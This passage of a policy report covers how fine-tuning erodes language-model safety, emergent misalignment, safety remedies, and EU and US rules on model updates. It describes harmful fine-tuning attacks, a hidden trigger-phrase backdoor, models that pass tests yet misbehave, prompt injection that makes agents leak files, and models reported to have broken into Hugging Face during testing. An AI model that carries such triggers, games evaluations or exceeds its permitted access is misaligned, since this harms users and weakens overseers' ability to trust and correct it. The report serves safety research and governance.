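| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Safety weakened more in some subjects than in others, including malware and fraud. Deliberate attacks weakened it far more. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, made it follow almost any harmful instruction.

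One explanation is that safety training is shallow. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites research suggesting that it mainly affects the first few words of an answer and a small part of the weights. If so, later training for another purpose can easily disturb it.

More recent results are mixed. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four small open-weight models on five harmless datasets, using four LoRA settings for each combination, and asked them 1,840 unsafe questions. Harmful answers generally increased during the first one or two passes through the training data and then declined. After five passes, the two larger models were about as safe as they had been at the start, one smaller model was safer, and only the smallest was less safe on average. Qi and colleagues tested their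 models after a single pass, when the models may have been close to their least safe.

Measurement errors can also account for part of the apparent damage. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained models on multiple-choice questions, the models sometimes answered safety questions with a single letter. The automatic judge rated many of these replies unsafe, although they made no sense and could hardly help anyone do harm.

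### Emergent misalignment

In a study first reported in 2025 and published in *Nature* in January 2026, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the study, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humanity. The original model gave no such answers to those questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

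Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the 20% comes from eight questions that the original team picked for their interesting answers. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o's August 2024 snapshot, which Azure's schedule keeps open to fine-tuning. They also trained 12 open-weight models on 5,400 code examples each and collected 720 answers from each model. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both very large, showed the effect in each of two runs.

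An insurer is unlikely to train its assistant on sabotaged code, but training on bad advice about ordinary subjects can also make a model misaligned. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial data raised Llama 3.3 70B's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. A company might accidentally cause a similar change by training a model on transcripts from a reckless sales team.

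Fine-tuning on good examples seems fairly safe. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets that cause emergent misalignment. For 12 of these datasets, they also trained comparison models on the same questions with good answers, and these models showed almost no emergent misalignment. The 3,202 test items covered eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. Models with the same overall rate of bad behaviour often misbehaved in very different ways, so one average score could hide the fault that matters most to a particular customer.

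Researchers still disagree about the cause. Some think the training strengthens a bad "persona" already present in the model, some think the model infers a harmful intention from its examples, and others blame the training process itself. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activations on a question before fine-tuning could help predict how badly it would answer afterwards. If that holds up, a developer could use those activations to decide which questions to test first.

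### Does a safety fix survive the customer's training?

The most direct test would be to fine-tune the old and corrected base models on the same customer data and check both for the fault. A developer could do this before each release with a few typical datasets. Research suggests that part of a fix usually survives fine-tuning, but that customers can't count on all of it surviving.

The larger models in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study ended up about as safe as they began. But Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial alignment lost more of it when trained on insecure code. They caution that the greater loss may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning.

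The timing of safety training may also matter. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) reports that safety built in during a model's initial training survives later fine-tuning substantially better than safety added afterwards. Most quick fixes come after initial training, because a developer won't repeat months of it to correct one fault.

A safety fix can still be useful after fine-tuning weakens it. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 Instant broke OpenAI's rules in 73% of the hard mental health conversations, and the October version did so in 7%. If a customer could fine-tune the October version, and doing so added 16 percentage points of failures, roughly what fine-tuning on Alpaca added to Llama 2 in a different test, the resulting model would fail 23% of the time. That would be more than three times the rate OpenAI published for the October version, but still far below the August version's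 rate.

### Remedies for fine-tuned models

A service can screen customers' training data, but this works best on data that is openly harmful. In 2023, Qi and colleagues submitted 100 harmful examples for training, and OpenAI's screening stopped none of them. GPT-4 flagged all 100 as harmful, so a better filter was possible even then. But GPT-4 did not flag a second set of ten examples, which contained nothing openly harmful but taught the model to obey every instruction. Screening also can't reject ordinary datasets such as Alpaca without making the service useless.

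Another method is to mix safety examples into the customer's data. When Qi and colleagues added 500 of them to the Alpaca dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of the most harmful answers after fine-tuning fell from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning. Adding 1,000 examples instead did not lower the rate further (22.1%). *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) got better results on three small models with methods designed to stop a model from forgetting earlier training. The best method preserved safety even when a large share of the training data was harmful.

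Stopping the training earlier can also help. In Schreiber and Goldstein's first run with DeepSeek-V3.1, the model had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, before it showed significant misalignment. In five of the seven runs where misalignment appeared, stopping early could avoid it and keep at least 90% of what the model had learned. OpenAI's service did not let them test GPT-4o partway through, so they made each training step much smaller, which removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all the task performance. But when they used hostile prompts, the early version of Qwen3-235B still behaved much like the fully trained one.

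Some researchers are trying to make safety training portable. *SafeGene* (2026) describes a reusable add-on that restores safety to fine-tuned models, and *EnchTable* (2025) transfers safety training in a similar way. If such add-ons became reliable, a developer could send one to every customer with a fine-tuned model instead of asking each to retrain. Customers would still have to test the result, because the add-on changes the weights their products depend on.

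Whichever method it uses, the customer or the service should test the finished model before anyone relies on it. A dishonest customer can cheat this test. Qi and colleagues trained a model to refuse harmful requests unless they ended with three particular words. The model gave the worst kind of answer to 4.2% of the test questions without those words and 63.3% with them. Most businesses have no reason to hide a trigger like this, but a model can develop one by accident. According to Domingues and colleagues, some remedies for emergent misalignment leave a model that passes standard tests but still misbehaves in certain contexts. The insurer should therefore test its model with real claims and its usual system prompt as well as standard questions.

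Outer safeguards are the only remedy here that a developer can apply to every fine-tuned model on its servers in one day. Text classifiers work the same way on a fine-tuned model as on its base model, but the developer should retest any probes because fine-tuning changes the activations they read. These safeguards do little against flattery in either model.

### Copies the developer can't reach

When a customer runs a model on its own computers, the developer can publish a safer version but can't install it. If a cloud company hosts the model, it can set a date to stop serving the old weights. AWS will stop serving Llama 3.1 8B and several other open-weight models on 30 March 2027, six months after giving notice, but a company that downloaded the same weights can run them for as long as it likes.

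An outdated model that a customer runs itself is like an unpatched PC, but it usually has no equivalent of Windows Update. Someone at the customer's company has to hear about the new version, download it, test it and repeat any fine-tuning.

An outdated model that gives careless advice endangers outsiders less than a hijacked PC does, because it mainly harms the people who use it. An AI agent that reads emails and can send files is more like the hijacked PC, because instructions hidden in a message could make it leak other people's data.

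A safer release does little to stop deliberate misuse, since the old weights remain available. It mainly helps organisations that want to run a safe product and may not know that theirs has a fault.

To help these organisations act, a notice should name the affected versions, describe the harm, and include a short test they can run on their fine-tuned copies. It should also suggest a temporary safeguard, but should not describe the weakness in enough detail to help an attacker.

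Customers can often install a safeguard faster than a new model. Meta's Llama Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian are models trained to detect harmful content. A company can run Llama Guard on its own machines beside the main model and update this filter without changing the model its product depends on. The company should first test the filter on its product's output, since Llama Guard, used as the judge in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study, classified meaningless single letters as unsafe.

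A cloud company can also extend its safeguards to a customer's own machines. In November 2026, Google Cloud began a limited preview of a gateway for AI agents that run outside its data centres. The customer installs the gateway locally and sends the agents' traffic through it, and the gateway applies safety rules and keeps records. The customer chooses whether to use the gateway and can presumably remove it later, so it doesn't let the model's developer force a change.

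Licences can create a duty to update, but they are hard to enforce. Qi and colleagues suggested that an open model's licence could require anyone who fine-tunes it to pass a set of safety tests before releasing the result. A developer could similarly require companies to replace a version within a fixed period after a serious warning. Large companies might comply because their lawyers read licences, but the developer often won't know who else has a copy, and criminals will ignore the terms.

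A paid support contract gives the developer more influence because the developer knows who the customer is and can withhold support. The contract could name a person to receive urgent notices, set a deadline for testing each fix, and end support for versions that are too old. In return, the developer could promise to repair the customer's current version for a year or two, so that the customer wouldn't always have to switch to a completely new model to get a safety fix.

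Such terms matter most on isolated government networks, where the developer may be unable to see how its model behaves or, as with Claude Gov, to replace it without the agency's approval. The contract could require the agency to report serious failures and to decide on each replacement within, say, 30 days. The agency could keep the previous version ready in case the new one failed during an operation. It would still decide what to install, but it couldn't put off deciding on a fix indefinitely without breaking the contract.

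## What do laws require of updates and of frozen versions?

EU law already treats home and business products differently for security updates. *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, covers connected devices and software sold in the EU. Its first annex requires products, where applicable, to install security updates automatically by default and to let users easily opt out or temporarily postpone an update. The Act's introductory text says automatic updates matter most for consumer products. It exempts products meant for professional networks, especially in factories and critical services, where an automatic update could interrupt work.

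That exemption covers only installation. The manufacturer must still make the fix available to everyone without delay, usually free of charge. Microsoft's current practice fits this rule better than its 2015 plan did. Everyone can now get a fix on the same day, and administrators decide when to install it.

Most of the Act doesn't apply yet. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability that attackers are actively using. They must send a warning within 24 hours, details within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The update duties start on 11 December 2027. Products already on the market by then are exempt from those duties unless substantially modified, so software that never changes can stay exempt indefinitely.

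The Act requires security support for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. But a manufacturer can stop fixing an old version once it has released a substantially modified one, provided that users can move to the new version free of charge and without additional costs. European Commission guidance from July 2026, as quoted by the law firm Lewis Silkin, limits "additional costs" to burdens, such as buying new hardware, that go beyond what people normally expect from a software update. Retesting a set of prompts probably doesn't qualify. If the Act applied to a pinned model, the developer could probably offer the new snapshot instead of fixing the old one, though the argument would be weaker if the new one cost more to use.

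### Does the Act reach a model in the cloud?

Whether the Act covers a model depends on how people reach it. According to another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, the Act covers an app installed on a phone but generally not a service used only through a web browser. The Act also covers remote computing that the manufacturer designed and that the product needs to perform one of its functions. ChatGPT's phone app can't answer anything without OpenAI's models, so the Act probably covers those models when people use them through the app but not when they use them through a browser.

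The rules for an API customer are clearest in a draft of the guidance from March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026). It gives the example of a banking app with a support chat that another company built and runs. The bank is responsible for the app's security and should treat the chat service like a bought-in component. Applied to AI, this gives roughly the following results:

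| How the model reaches people | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|
| The developer's own installed app | The Act covers the app and the models it depends on |
| The developer's website | Generally outside the Act |
| Another company's installed app that calls the API | That company is responsible for the app and must check the model's security |
| A free open-weight model that earns its developer nothing | Generally outside the Act, but a company that builds it into a paid product is responsible for the product |

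The draft also says that a major change to a third-party cloud service is not a substantial modification of the customer's product. If a developer replaced a classifier overnight, its customers would not need a new formal assessment, although they might have to update their own risk assessments.

It is less clear whether fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification, which would make the business that did it a manufacturer. The law firm CMS calls fine-tuning a strong indicator of substantial modification, but the Act's test is whether the change affects compliance with the cybersecurity requirements or alters the product's intended purpose. Training a claims assistant on 400 good summaries might do neither.

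### Is a behavioural fix a security update?

The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. If instructions hidden in an email can make an AI agent leak files, a change that prevents this is clearly a security update. Training a model not to flatter people probably doesn't qualify, because no attacker is involved. The Act leaves other safety risks to other laws, including the EU's general product safety rules. The October 2025 retraining of GPT-5 Instant would therefore have been a safety change but probably not a security update.

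Jailbreaks are harder to classify. Someone who tricks a model into explaining how to make a poison exploits a weakness, but the likely victims have no connection to the product. The Act mainly protects devices, data and functions, and the published guidance doesn't settle how to classify jailbreaks.

Manufacturers must also supply security updates separately from new features where this is technically feasible. A developer can usually do this when the fix is a classifier, but usually not when it requires new weights, so the exception for technical feasibility would probably apply to new weights. The Act would then allow the developer to deliver a security fix together with changes the customer didn't want.

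### Which laws push developers to act quickly?

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. These developers must test their models, including with simulated attacks, and reduce the systemic risks they find. They must also report serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health, to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay, along with possible remedies.

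The AI Act sets no deadline for delivering a fix and doesn't distinguish between consumers and enterprises. Letting enterprises pin a version doesn't end the developer's duties, which apply for as long as the model is on the market. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance. OpenAI will have removed GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from its standard API by then.

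The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. The AI Act also lets the Commission require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, so it could make the developer withdraw a dangerous snapshot even if businesses had pinned it.

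The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). One incident had already raised doubts about the reporting system. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face while being tested. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Yicai.

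Consumers in the EU have a more direct right to updates under the Digital Content Directive of 2019. It covers digital services that people pay for and many that they get in exchange for personal data, so it probably covers free chatbots. The supplier must provide the updates, including security updates, needed to keep the service as good as the contract promised and as consumers can reasonably expect. If a consumer doesn't install an update, the supplier isn't responsible for the resulting fault, as long as it explained the consequences of not installing it and gave proper instructions.

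The directive is stricter about changes that go beyond keeping the service up to standard. The contract must allow the change and give a valid reason for it, and the supplier can't charge the consumer extra. If the change makes the service noticeably worse, the supplier must give reasonable advance notice, and the consumer has 30 days to cancel free of charge. This right to cancel doesn't apply if the supplier lets the consumer keep the unchanged version at no extra cost and that version still meets the required standard.

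This comes close to giving consumers a right to pin, but it would not protect an old model that had become unsafe. A subscriber who lost GPT-4o could argue that the service had become worse, while OpenAI could answer that the newer model was needed to meet the standard people can reasonably expect. The directive doesn't settle which argument prevails when an update fixes the service in one way and worsens it in another.

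California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, has applied since 1 January 2026. An operator must have a procedure to keep its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, including by referring users at risk to crisis services. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default have the chatbot remind them at least every three hours to take a break. A person harmed by a violation can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

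The law doesn't require operators to use the newest model, and it exempts chatbots that businesses use only for purposes such as customer service. But its duties fall on whoever offers the companion chatbot to the public, so a company that builds one on a pinned snapshot must make the procedure work with that snapshot, perhaps by adding its own filter.

### Which rules favour controlled change?

The AI Act also has rules for high-risk systems, such as those that help choose job applicants or set health insurance prices. The provider must assess such a system before selling it, and again after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the first assessment and it affects compliance with the high-risk rules or changes the system's intended purpose. A system that summarises claims for staff is probably not high-risk, but one that helps an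 insurer set prices for individual customers would be.

If the maker of a hiring tool moved to a safer model snapshot, it would have to check whether the tool's accuracy or treatment of applicants had changed enough to require a new assessment. Under the AI Act, changes to a system that keeps learning after release don't count as substantial modifications if the maker planned and documented them in the first assessment. Makers of other systems can also plan for likely changes, since the definition of a substantial modification covers only unplanned ones.

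The EU postponed these rules in July 2026, and they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Systems already on the market generally stay outside the rules until their design changes significantly. Like the Cyber Resilience Act, the AI Act therefore gives companies a reason not to change an old product, even when an update would make it safer.

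### How does a predetermined change control plan work?

A significant change to a medical device's software normally needs a new application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In December 2022, Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, which lets the FDA approve some device changes before the manufacturer makes them. The FDA published final guidance on using these plans for AI devices two years later.

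In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Once it has authorised both, the manufacturer can make the agreed changes without another application, as long as it follows the plan.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software twice a year on new scans from the same types of scanner. Each new version would have to find at least 92% of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans, without raising more false alarms than the current version. The company could release a version that passed to hospitals at once, but if a version found only 90%, the company would keep the current one in use. To make the software detect brain tumours too, the company would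 have to submit a new application.

Such a plan could probably cover some of an AI developer's safety changes. A device maker that builds on a pinned snapshot could list "replace the snapshot with a newer one from the same family" as an expected change and specify the tests. But the FDA wants specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and a new snapshot can change almost any answer. The FDA might accept such a plan for a device that only sorts reports into five categories, but is less likely to accept it for a device that talks freely with patients.

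A classifier that the developer changes without warning is a bigger problem, because the device maker can't test the changes first. The maker would need its own copy of the model or a contract that gives it advance notice. It also needs to prepare for urgent faults, since it may have to correct or recall a dangerous device whether or not it has an authorised plan.

US law already sets two schedules for fixing cybersecurity flaws in connected medical devices. Manufacturers must be able to fix known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a "reasonably justified regular cycle", and critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible outside that cycle. The schedule depends on how dangerous the flaw is, so the same hospital can receive fixes on both.

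### Do bank rules require a frozen model?

Defenders of pinning often cite US bank supervision. In 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7, regulators told banks to validate their models, including those bought from vendors, and to validate material changes. They also told banks to plan for the loss of a vendor's model. A bank that followed this guidance had good reason to object if a vendor replaced a model overnight.

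The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026 and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks and co-issued the new guidance, says generative and agentic AI models are "novel and rapidly evolving" and outside the guidance's scope. The guidance still covers other AI, such as a conventional credit-scoring model, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*.

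Even where the bank regulators' guidance applies, it sets no enforceable standards, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*, so a bank can't cite it as a legal bar to updating a chatbot. The bank may still want to test the new version first, because a faulty chatbot could cause it to break consumer protection or lending laws. American Banker criticised the guidance for leaving banks to sort out many concerns about AI on their own, especially concerns about agents.

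### Who is liable when a customer declines a fix?

Contracts between developers and businesses leave much of this open. Developers promise the notice periods described earlier, but the standard terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 had no specific rule for a customer who declines a safety change. Both companies generally limited their liability to about what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months, so a business that had paid $50,000 in that time could not expect to recover a $2 million loss from either.

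Google Cloud's general terms in 2025 required Google to give 12 months' notice before discontinuing a service or an important function, unless it supplied a materially similar replacement. That exception probably allowed Google to retire one Gemini model with less notice if it offered another. The terms also let Google make changes to deal with a "material security risk", but it was unclear whether this included a model that gives dangerous advice.

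Some contracts protect customers against copyright claims only if they use the developer's safeguards. Microsoft promises to defend Azure customers against certain copyright claims over a model's output if they use the safeguards it requires. In 2025 it generally gave existing customers six months to adopt a new safeguard or lose this protection. OpenAI's promise to defend API customers did not cover those who had disabled or ignored its safety features. A similar clause for safety changes could let a business stay on an old snapshot after a deadline but make it pay for any harm that the newer one would have prevented.

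A contract can divide the cost between two companies, but it can't take away an injured person's rights. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including cloud software, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. A manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply an update needed for safety if it was able to supply one. It is generally not liable if it supplied the update and the product's owner didn't install it.

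That rule fits a self-hosted model well. If the developer published a corrected version and warned its customers, a company that ignored the warning would be in a weak position. The rule is harder to apply to a pinned snapshot on the developer's own servers. Suppose the maker of a symptom checker stays on an old snapshot for ten months after a fix, and the checker encourages a user to stop taking a vital medicine. The maker would probably be liable because it sold the defective product. The developer would argue that it had offered the fix and the maker had declined it. The injured user could reply that the developer kept supplying the old snapshot and could have stopped. The directive doesn't deal with this case directly, so the courts will have to decide.

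US law is even less settled, because courts are still working out when a chatbot counts as a product. A business that declines a fix should also check its insurance. US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard policies left significant gaps in cover, according to a report by MIT and the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, cited in American Banker.
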